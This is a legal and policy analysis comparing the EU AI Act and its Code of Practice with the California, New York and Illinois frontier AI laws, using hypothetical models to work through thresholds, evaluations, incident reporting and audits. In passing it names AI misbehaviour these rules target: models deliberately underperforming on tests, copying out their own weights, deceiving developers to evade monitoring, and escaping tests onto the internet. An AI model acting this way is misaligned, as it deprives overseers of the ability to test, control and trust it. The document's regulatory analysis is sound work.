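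Defenders of the threshold can argue that it is meant only to select models for closer scrutiny, and that including a harmless model creates only some paperwork for its developer. That is a fair response to the objection that the threshold catches harmless models, but it doesn't address dangerous models that fall below it. Governor Newsom raised this problem when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, warning that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", but a year later he signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold.

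The EU deals with such a model by designating it. California's legislature considered a weaker approach. According to CSIS, a draft of SB 53 would have required the Attorney General to report to the legislature if less well-resourced developers, or ones well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The law would not have covered those developers until the legislature voted to include them. The final law omitted this reporting requirement.

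A fixed threshold can also cover companies it wasn't meant for while missing capable models. In *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Orrick expected more models to cross 10^26 operations as computing improved and investment grew, which would extend the law to companies the legislature didn't have in mind. But better training methods also let developers build equally capable models with less compute, and Nesov's guesses suggest this could matter soon. If Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 operations to train the first version of Fable 5, and methods have since become three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with 10^26. Any further improvement would take an equally capable model below the state threshold.

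*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, compared thresholds based on the developer, cost, a model's capabilities and the model's impact. It preferred compute to other measures of cost but recommended combining it with other kinds of evidence.

Some people would rather regulate companies by their size or spending. Their case has grown stronger as individual training runs have become a smaller part of what developers do. SB 1047 paired its 10^26 threshold with a minimum cost of $100 million for the run. According to Epoch's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost it close to $10 billion between July and September 2026, which would pay for almost a hundred runs at that price. Much of a developer's spending goes to experiments and serving customers, which a test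 based on one model's training doesn't count. A company also can't escape a spending test by keeping one run just under the limit.

Two state proposals include tests based on a developer's finances or size. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and would cover a developer that spent at least $100 million over the previous year and has at least one model that cost $5 million or more. CSIS thinks the low $5 million threshold may be aimed at models like R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly cost only $6 million to train but followed a great deal of earlier work. A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists tests that include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, and more than 500 employees working on AI.

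A test of company size based on revenue would miss a laboratory with billions from investors but no product, though one based on research spending would catch it. But any test of size alone would also catch large companies whose models are small and harmless, which is why the Michigan bill and the ballot measure both include criteria for the company's models too. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that if five or ten more states each choose their own measure, developers will have to follow a different set of rules for each. It recommends that states share one definition of the frontier based on national and international standards.

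The current state laws apply their main duties only to companies that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. This combines the weaknesses of the two tests, because a rich company with an efficient model can fall below the compute threshold, and a poor company with a huge model can fall below the revenue one. In the EU, a model enters the stricter tier if its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations or if the Commission designates it. That covers more of the models that matter, but leaves developers less sure in advance whether the stricter rules will apply to them.

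California may soon move away from thresholds. In November 2026, a review that Governor Newsom had ordered recommended that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature took that phrase literally, the standards would apply regardless of the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

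## What EU law requires of a covered developer

The AI Act imposes a few binding but vague duties on an American developer. The Code of Practice sets out a long list of more precise duties, which the developer can decline.

### The duties in the Act

Article 53 requires a developer to prepare technical documentation, a training summary and a copyright policy, and to give companies that build products on its model the information they need. Copyright owners in the EU can opt out of having companies mine their work for data, and the policy must include a way to detect and respect those opt-outs, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Signatories of the Code go further by promising not to get around paywalls and to keep their web crawlers away from sites known for piracy, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose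 AI Code of Practice*.

The European Union's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (Article 55) sets out four broadly worded duties. Developers must evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, sale and use. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and maintain "adequate" cybersecurity.

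The article sets no pass mark for evaluations, no deadline in days and no maximum acceptable level of risk. Its duty to reduce systemic risks covers only risks that meet the Act's definition. Such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's wide reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

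### One model under the Code

Suppose a San Francisco company has signed the Code and is training Heron, its first model above 10^25 operations. It plans to start selling Heron in Europe on 1 July 2027. The Code's ten safety and security commitments, which appear in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require work from the company from the middle of training until long after the launch.

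On 1 February the company learns that the training run will cross the threshold, so it must notify the Commission by 15 February. It then has four weeks, until 15 March, to approve a safety framework, and another five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework describes how the company will assess and reduce risks, who is responsible, and when during training it will run quick tests. It must also forecast when the company will have a model with a higher level of risk than any of its existing ones.

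Next the company identifies Heron's risks. Four are compulsory for every signatory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, such as using targeted persuasion to distort the beliefs of a large population or of important decision-makers.

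The company must also look for other systemic risks, starting from a list of examples that includes major accidents, discrimination and the concentration of power. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios describing how the harm might happen.

The company then divides each of the four compulsory risks into tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier Heron hasn't reached. For cyberattacks, the company might decide that a model enters the "high" tier when it can complete half the tasks in a simulated break-in to a corporate network. This test and threshold are invented for the example, because the Code doesn't supply any.

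To find out where Heron falls, the company must run tests that at least match the state of the art. Its testers must be as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the criminals in its scenarios would be. Where appropriate, they should have access to a version with few or no safeguards. They must also minimise the chance that Heron deliberately underperforms when it detects a test. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

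Outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have already completed the whole assessment. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially add to the risk. Heron is the most capable model its developer has made, so it probably wouldn't qualify. The second exception is for a company that searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still can't find a qualified evaluator. That company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

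Suppose Heron completes 45 percent of the tasks in the simulated break-in. That is below the company's 50 percent line, but the Code requires a safety margin because the testers may have missed something and the model may improve after release. If the margin is ten points, the company must treat Heron as a "high" risk, and it needs stronger safeguards and another round of assessment before it can go ahead. A signatory commits to proceed with a model's development, sale or use only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary. This commitment is closer to a ban on releasing dangerous models than anything in Article 55, although the developer decides whether it applies.

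The company must also protect Heron's weights from theft. It chooses its own security goal, but the goal must cover at least two kinds of attacker. The first is an outside group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The second is insiders, including Heron itself, which might try to copy its own weights out of the company's systems. The Code doesn't expressly require defences against a foreign intelligence service, though the company must consider any other attackers it expects. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

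The company must give the AI Office access to a report on the model by the launch on 1 July. The report contains the company's reasons for accepting the risks, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, the evaluation results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also outlines how the company intends to develop Heron over the next six months. The company can redact the report only where national security law requires it. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can have another 15 business days, until 22 July, provided it hands over an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. Europeans could therefore be using Heron for three weeks before the regulator sees the full test results. In either case, the company can launch without waiting for the AI Office to approve the model.

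After launch, the company must keep watching how Heron behaves and give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days. As long as Heron is among its most capable models, the company must usually update the report at least every six months. If the company deliberately makes a change that undermines its case for accepting the risks, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change.

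Serious incidents have the tightest deadlines.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

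The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. Indirect involvement counts, and so does a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm. If the company discovers on 1 September that criminals used Heron to break into a retailer's customer records, its first report is due by 6 September. That report covers the harm, the known chain of events and the company's response, and the root cause analysis can follow later. The company must send an update at least every four weeks, so the first update is due by 4 October. If it resolves the incident on 1 November, its final report is due by 31 December.

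### What signing changes

If Heron's developer reported the break-in on day six, it would have broken the Code but not necessarily the law. To find a violation of the Act, the Commission would have to conclude that six days was an "undue delay". Meeting every deadline in the Code wouldn't guarantee compliance with the Act either. The Code is meant to help companies show compliance, but it states that "adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence" of it.

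The Act reserves stronger protection for companies that follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. These companies receive a presumption of conformity, which means they are assumed to meet the duties the standard covers unless shown otherwise. Article 55 lets developers rely on a code only until such a standard exists.

The July 2026 amendments made the Code's lower status explicit. The recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and confirm that they don't create a presumption of conformity. For that reason, legislators removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act. Companies can still rely on a code that has passed an adequacy assessment. The Commission gave its opinion on 1 August 2025 that this Code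 meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

A signatory therefore gets a route that the regulator has accepted in advance, and the European Commission promises it less paperwork. A company that doesn't sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, such a company has to report its measures to the AI Office and may receive more requests for information. xAI is in this position for transparency and copyright. The guidelines aren't legally binding either, but they will guide enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

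Neither the Act nor the Code specifies how closely a company's own measures must match the Code. But a company that refuses to sign can't ignore the Code entirely, because Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. If most leading developers test their models as the Code describes, the Commission can cite their practice as evidence of the state of the art.

### How much the developer decides

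The developer sets its own acceptable level of risk. Heron's company set the "high" tier for cyberattacks at completing half the tasks in its simulation, but it could have chosen 80 percent and released the model without further safeguards. It would have had to justify that choice to the AI Office, which could reject the justification. But neither the Act nor the Code sets a number that an official could cite to show that 80 percent was too high.

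OpenAI's framework is an example of a developer choosing the threshold. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI defines systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Those figures closely match California's definition of catastrophic risk. The AI Act's definition has no minimum number of deaths and includes harm to fundamental rights, which may involve no deaths or property damage. A single definition is convenient because OpenAI wrote the framework for both regimes, but it puts an American threshold in a document written partly for the EU, which is the reverse of what the Brussels effect predicts. OpenAI's definition can't relax the Code's incident-reporting rules, which require a report after even a single death.

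Much of the Code also depends on the word "appropriate". A signatory must use appropriate safeguards, write appropriate scenarios and include an appropriate safety margin. The glossary defines the word as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It defines best practice as what the providers of these models accept as best. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, so a small group of companies has a large say in the standard that applies to it.

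The Code is stricter about how developers measure a danger than about how far they must reduce it. Evaluations and risk modelling must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. If one laboratory finds a better way to detect when a model is underperforming on purpose, its competitors can't defend an older method merely because everyone else still uses it. Safeguards usually need only be appropriate, although under the Code's recitals this will often mean the state of the art.

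Leaving this much open is defensible. A fixed list of tests from July 2025 would already be out of date, and the Code lets companies use more efficient methods that work at least as well. But the AI Office then has to judge each company's choices case by case, which takes expertise and time.

The public will find it hard to help with that job. A signatory must publish a summary of its framework and its model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It can remove sensitive commercial information from what it publishes, and it doesn't have to publish a report on a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The Code therefore makes publication conditional, although CSIS lists publishing a safety framework among the duties common to the European and American rules. The AI Office receives far more, but the Act requires it to keep what it receives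 under Article 55 confidential. An outside researcher may be unable to tell whether Heron's developer followed its own framework.

Other parts of the Code leave a company less discretion because they require specific actions, such as reporting a breach within five days and giving the AI Office an unredacted framework. These commitments limit what a developer can hide from the regulator much more than they limit the risks it can take.

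### Complaints from both sides

CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objected to the Code the day it came out. In CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), policy manager Boniface de Champris called the safety measures "overly prescriptive and disproportionate", citing outside evaluation, and argued that key parts of the Code went beyond the Act. De Champris thought the copyright chapter had got worse during drafting because it now included a complaints system and specific requirements for search engines. De Champris argued that companies that signed would therefore be worse off than companies that didn't.

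The official answer, which the law firm Paul, Weiss quotes, is that the Code helps developers meet their existing obligations "without creating new ones". Supporters also point to the drafting process. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the text to 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including developers. Andrews reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the Code as "co-designed" and aligned with the industry's needs.

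The arguments above don't fully answer the point that the Code requires outside evaluation and the Act doesn't. A better reply is that a company can refuse to sign the Code and try to persuade the Commission that its in-house testing is adequate. This option also weakens the claim that signatories are at a disadvantage, because a company that refuses has to show that its own methods are good enough, and hiring outside evaluators may be cheaper.

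Politicians who had negotiated the Act made the opposite complaint. The third draft, from March 2025, made it optional for developers to assess certain risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The negotiators called this "dangerous, undemocratic", according to Fortune (2025), and worried that the Commission might be trying to please the Trump administration. CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), an open letter, objected that the draft also made it voluntary to address the risks of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

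The final Code partly accommodated them. A signatory must now draw on all these examples when listing possible risks. But only the four compulsory risks are systemic by definition, and a signatory can drop any other risk that isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities. Older and smaller models also show racial bias, for example, so Heron's developer could conclude that bias isn't a systemic risk and do nothing more about it under this part of the Code.

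The drafters can defend this by citing the Act, whose definition of systemic risk contains the same condition. The negotiators can reply that the definition also names fundamental rights. In March they argued that the draft confused the test for which models the Act covers with the question of which harms their developers must address. If they are right, a developer could follow the Code on this point and still fail to comply with the Act, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

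Members of the European Parliament from several parties protested again in July, shortly before publication. They complained about the "last-minute removal" of public transparency and the weakening of the provisions on assessing and mitigating risk (Bertuzzi 2025, *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*). They also objected that most developers had reportedly received the full final draft, while the Commission had not consulted Parliament about the changes.

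The critics soon divided. Within days, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who lead Parliament's working group on the Act, accepted the Code as a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025). Benifei argued that developers had won important concessions and so had "no excuse not to uphold the Code". Axel Voss, another of the Act's negotiators, still thought the Code narrowed the law. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" but called it the best framework of its kind in the world. At least on transparency, the final text supports the lawmakers' complaint, because it lets a developer keep its whole framework from the public unless publishing a summary is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

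## What the state laws require

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework on its website, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The developer is therefore legally required to follow its own policy.

### The framework in California

The law lists ten topics that a framework must cover. Most of them concern what the developer does with a model:

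- how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
- which safeguards it applies as a result;
- how it reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company;
- how it uses outside assessors;
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models from theft.

The other topics include internal governance, incident response, and the use of national and international standards. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic. Gluck points out that neither California's law nor New York's explicitly requires any specific test. A developer that thinks a multiple-choice virology quiz adequately tests for biological risk can write that into its framework.

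The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from a model giving out information that people could find in much the same form outside an AI model. It also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities. The law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

A developer may black out parts of what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 doesn't require it to send that version to the state.

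### Reports on new models

A developer must publish the transparency report on a new or substantially modified frontier model by the day of release. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, the developer's website and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow the framework. It can put all this in the "system card", the technical document that leading developers were already publishing with new models.

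SB 53 forbids any frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A developer with little testing to summarise therefore can't claim to have done more. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A wrong statement doesn't break the law if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

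### Incidents in California

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from January 2027 the Office must produce a yearly summary without identifying details.

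Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

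SB 53 wouldn't require a developer to report that a foreign government had stolen the weights of the best American model if nobody was hurt as a result. The developer would have to report a model that tricked its monitors in the way the last item describes, even if no harm followed.

### Whistleblowers in California

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a colleague on the risk staff with authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The developer can't punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. If an employee is fired and sues, the employee only has to show that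 the report probably contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection. The final text partly supports that criticism. SB 53's special protection doesn't cover engineers who build products or contractors, although Gluck's comparison of the two laws includes contractors. But California's general whistleblower law covers every employee in the state who reports a violation of a statute, as METR explains, and that includes violations of SB 53. Neither protection covers an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 doesn't require models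 to be safe, so a company could take a serious risk while complying with it.

The whistleblower rules cover more models than the rest of the law because they apply to dangers from any "foundation model", a term with no compute threshold. A safety researcher at a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic danger from a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even though the state does not require the company to produce a transparency report on it.

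### What New York changes

The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten topics. Gluck doubts that "handles" means much more than California's "approaches". "In detail" probably matters more, since a sentence or two on each topic might satisfy California's law but would be hard to defend under New York's.

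New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call this and other provisions "a marked departure" from California's law. The period begins when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first, so a company can't extend the deadline by delaying its formal conclusion.

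The disclosure statement that large developers file with the new office in the Department of Financial Services resembles a business registration more than a safety document. It lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, and the company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the details change. Large developers also share the cost of running the office. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and California has no equivalent. The list will show the public which companies accept that the law covers them.

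When it writes further rules, the office may consider making developers send it their frameworks or provide more information after an incident.

New York has no equivalent of California's whistleblower section. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, earlier drafts included whistleblower protections and third-party audits, but the final version dropped both.

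### What Illinois changes

Illinois also has a 72-hour deadline and requires a disclosure statement, which developers must renew every year. The duties on transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection start with the Act in January 2027, because the enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly delays only the framework and the audit. Some accounts give the wrong impression of when the law begins, such as Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, which reports that legislators moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

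The main addition in Illinois's law is the audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as "a significant step further" than the other two states went. Large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

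The developer must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and take no notes. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. The report must explain any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Once the developer has the report, it has 30 days to release a redacted copy to the public, along with a summary. The state also receives the redacted copy.

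Because the audit checks procedure, not safety, an auditor can truthfully report compliance when a framework promises one weak test and the company runs it. The audit is much better suited to catching a company that skips a strong test it promised.

It's unclear whether enough good auditors will exist by 2028. Representative Daniel Didech told Rewind 93.5 that small specialist firms and the big international accounting firms could do the work. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits but that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. California has so far chosen a voluntary scheme. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that one new state law creates a class of government-approved auditors and another will require AI auditors to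 register from 2029, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. According to CSIS, the legislature added outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passage.

Illinois protects the same risk staff as California. It also amended its general Whistleblower Act to stop employers from retaliating against anyone who in good faith discloses a violation of SB 315. The amendment doesn't specify whom the employee must tell, so METR thinks it may cover going to the press. The Whistleblower Act already protected employees who tell a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if no law is broken. The product engineer who lacks protection in California would be protected in Illinois if Illinois employment law applies to them.

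### The four regimes compared

| | EU (Act and Code) | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; other systemic risks the developer identifies | Expert-level help with weapons of those kinds; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without human oversight; a model evading control; all only above 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Same as California | Same as California |
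| Documents owed | Technical documentation, copyright policy and training summary; under the Code, a framework and a report on each model | Framework; report on each new frontier model; summaries of risks from internal use | Same as California, with a more detailed framework, plus a disclosure statement | Same as California, with the framework from 2028, plus a disclosure statement and an audit report |
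| Publication | Training summary; summaries of the framework and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Framework and model reports, with redactions | Same as California | Same as California, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit |
| Outside evaluation | The Code requires it for models, with two exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used evaluators | Same as California | Optional for models; yearly audit of procedure from 2028 |
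| Incident deadlines | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
| Whistleblowers | EU directive protects staff with contracts under EU law; signatories of the Code also promise not to retaliate | Risk staff who report dangers or violations; all staff who report violations | No provision in the Act | Risk staff who report dangers or violations; all staff who report violations, and dangers if they go to an agency |

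EU rules cover a wider range of harms than the state laws and are stricter about evaluation. The AI Office also receives a signatory's test results around the time of launch. Before a release, the states receive only what the developer tells the public.

The state laws require developers to publish more than the EU rules do. Under California's law, anyone can read a large developer's framework and compare it with the report on a new model to look for gaps.

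Incident deadlines are harder to rank. The law firm Freshfields found similar timing in California and the EU, but it compared SB 53 with the EU's 15-day rule for high-risk AI systems, not the rule for general-purpose models. If a developer lost control of a model and one person died, with no one else in danger, the company would have 72 hours to report it in New York or Illinois, 10 days under the Code and 15 days in California. The Code sets a shorter deadline than any of the three states for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, unless lives are at imminent risk. The Code also covers much more. For example, the theft of customer records with Heron's help, which its developer had five days to report in Europe, wouldn't be a critical safety incident in any of the three states. But the states require developers to report some cases of deception in which nobody has been harmed, while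 the Code's deadlines all depend on a listed harm.

### A skipped test

Suppose a large frontier developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new frontier model for four weeks before release, to see whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The company has also signed the EU's Code. Running late, it releases a model called Kestrel in California and Europe on 1 March 2027 without the test.

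The company has broken California law. The Attorney General has to show only that the framework called for the test and the company didn't do it, not that Kestrel is dangerous or that anyone was hurt. The penalty can reach $1 million. If the transparency report claims that outside biologists tested Kestrel, that is probably a second violation. If the report is accurate, any reader who compares it with the framework may notice that the test is missing. Otherwise the state would have to rely on an employee coming forward, because California has no auditor to check. SB 53 itself provides for a fine in this situation and doesn't expressly let the state order the company to run the test or withdraw the model.

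The company might have avoided the violation by deleting the promise before it released Kestrel, but deleting it on 2 March would be too late. If it had changed its framework on 20 February, it would have had until 22 March, three weeks after the release, to publish the new version and its reasons. The Attorney General could argue that the published version still applied until the company replaced it, but the statute doesn't settle the point.

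In the EU, the company has departed from the Code, because signatories commit to implementing their frameworks, but whether it has also broken the Act depends on how well it tested Kestrel. If its own biologists ran an equally good test, it may have met Article 55's duty to evaluate the model to the state of the art, though it would have to explain why it used no outside evaluators. If nobody tested Kestrel for biological risk, the company has very likely breached Article 55. It must report its evaluation results and the role of outside evaluators to the AI Office, so officials could find the gap without a whistleblower. They could then demand more information, test Kestrel themselves or order the company to reduce the risk.

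If the framework had never mentioned biologists, California would have no case over the missing test, but the company's position under Article 55 would be the same.

### Promising less

The main objection to SB 53 rests on this difference. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a company could announce that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" and still comply. It could also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new policy. A company that found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale would have to reduce it only if its own framework required it. The advocacy group calls the law "a good first step for transparency" but wants any federal version to include minimum standards and a way to verify compliance.

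SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A developer probably couldn't comply by publishing a page saying that it does nothing to manage these risks, since the page would contain no protocols, and the Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to publish a compliant document. But a framework with a few undemanding tests and vague safeguards would be much harder to challenge. The law also gives companies a reason to write a framework like this. A developer that runs nine of the ten tests it promised violates the law, even though it ran more tests than a developer that complied by promising two and running both.

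In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation could still cite the RAISE Act as a better model because it required reasonable safeguards and banned unreasonably risky releases. Since the act was amended, the group's objection also applies to New York, except for the demand for detail. Illinois's audits address the complaint about verification but not the complaint about standards.

Defenders of SB 53 reply that it was meant to make companies accountable and produce evidence before legislators set standards. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability that the state can enforce. Ziosi and the other contributors to the Carnegie report argue that legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules, and that better evidence about AI risks will help them write good ones. They accept that California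 still needs stronger evaluation and enough information about serious incidents. A company that weakens its framework must also publicly explain the change, and journalists, customers and lawmakers can then criticise its explanation.

That is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but the plan works only if companies disclose useful information. A developer that promises little also produces little evidence, and the companies with the weakest practices have the most to gain from promising little. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which proposed the approach, warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and cited the tobacco industry's success in misleading the public.

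For now, European law may do more than SB 53 to discourage thin frameworks. A developer that writes one framework for both the EU and California, as OpenAI has, must include enough to satisfy the AI Office. Once the developer publishes it as its California framework, the state's Attorney General can enforce its commitments too. But a company could avoid this by giving the AI Office a demanding framework and publishing a weaker one for California.

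## Models still in testing or used only inside the company

The EU's duties for general-purpose models depend on a developer placing a model on the European market, but California's depend on a developer training one, so they can apply to a model that nobody outside the company has used.

Developers often use a model for months before they sell it. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) of Apollo Research gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had for six months before its public release. Pistillo also cites a METR estimate that the best internal models in early 2026 were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Staff use these models to write code and help build the next generation, so a model could cause serious harm before it is sold.

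In October 2026 the AI Act's scientific panel warned that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents may be going unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Some of these models may never be sold. Pistillo points out that a company can use a model only internally for the model's whole life, which might put it outside a law that applies only once a model is sold.

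### What the AI Act leaves out

Under Article 2, the chapter on general-purpose models does not cover a model on sale only in the United States. It also appears not to cover a model that is not on sale anywhere.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are marketed. Article 2(8), which appears in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, also excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company markets it or puts it into service. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for first use, including its own use in the EU.

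Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions from the Act, but an AI agent's escape from a test onto the internet would hardly count as such testing. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, meant to gather data and check that the system complies with the law.

Article 2(6) separately and permanently exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for "scientific research and development". A company might hope to use this exemption for a model that only does AI research. Pistillo thinks the exemption is much narrower than that, because the Act's recitals distinguish scientific research from product-oriented research, which they exempt only until the resulting model goes on sale or into service.

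The Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can run at full production scale. By analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific, and finding ways to use the company's chips more efficiently would be product-oriented. Pistillo accepts that the analogy is imperfect. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific but enormous, and research with no product in mind may still end up in the next model.

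Under Recital 97, if a company builds its own model into its own system and then sells that system or puts it into service, the model is treated as being on the market. (Recitals explain a law's articles and can't override them.) There is an exception for models used in "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for other people and don't affect anyone's rights. But under the recital, as reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, concludes that the exception isn't available for those models.

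### The argument over testing

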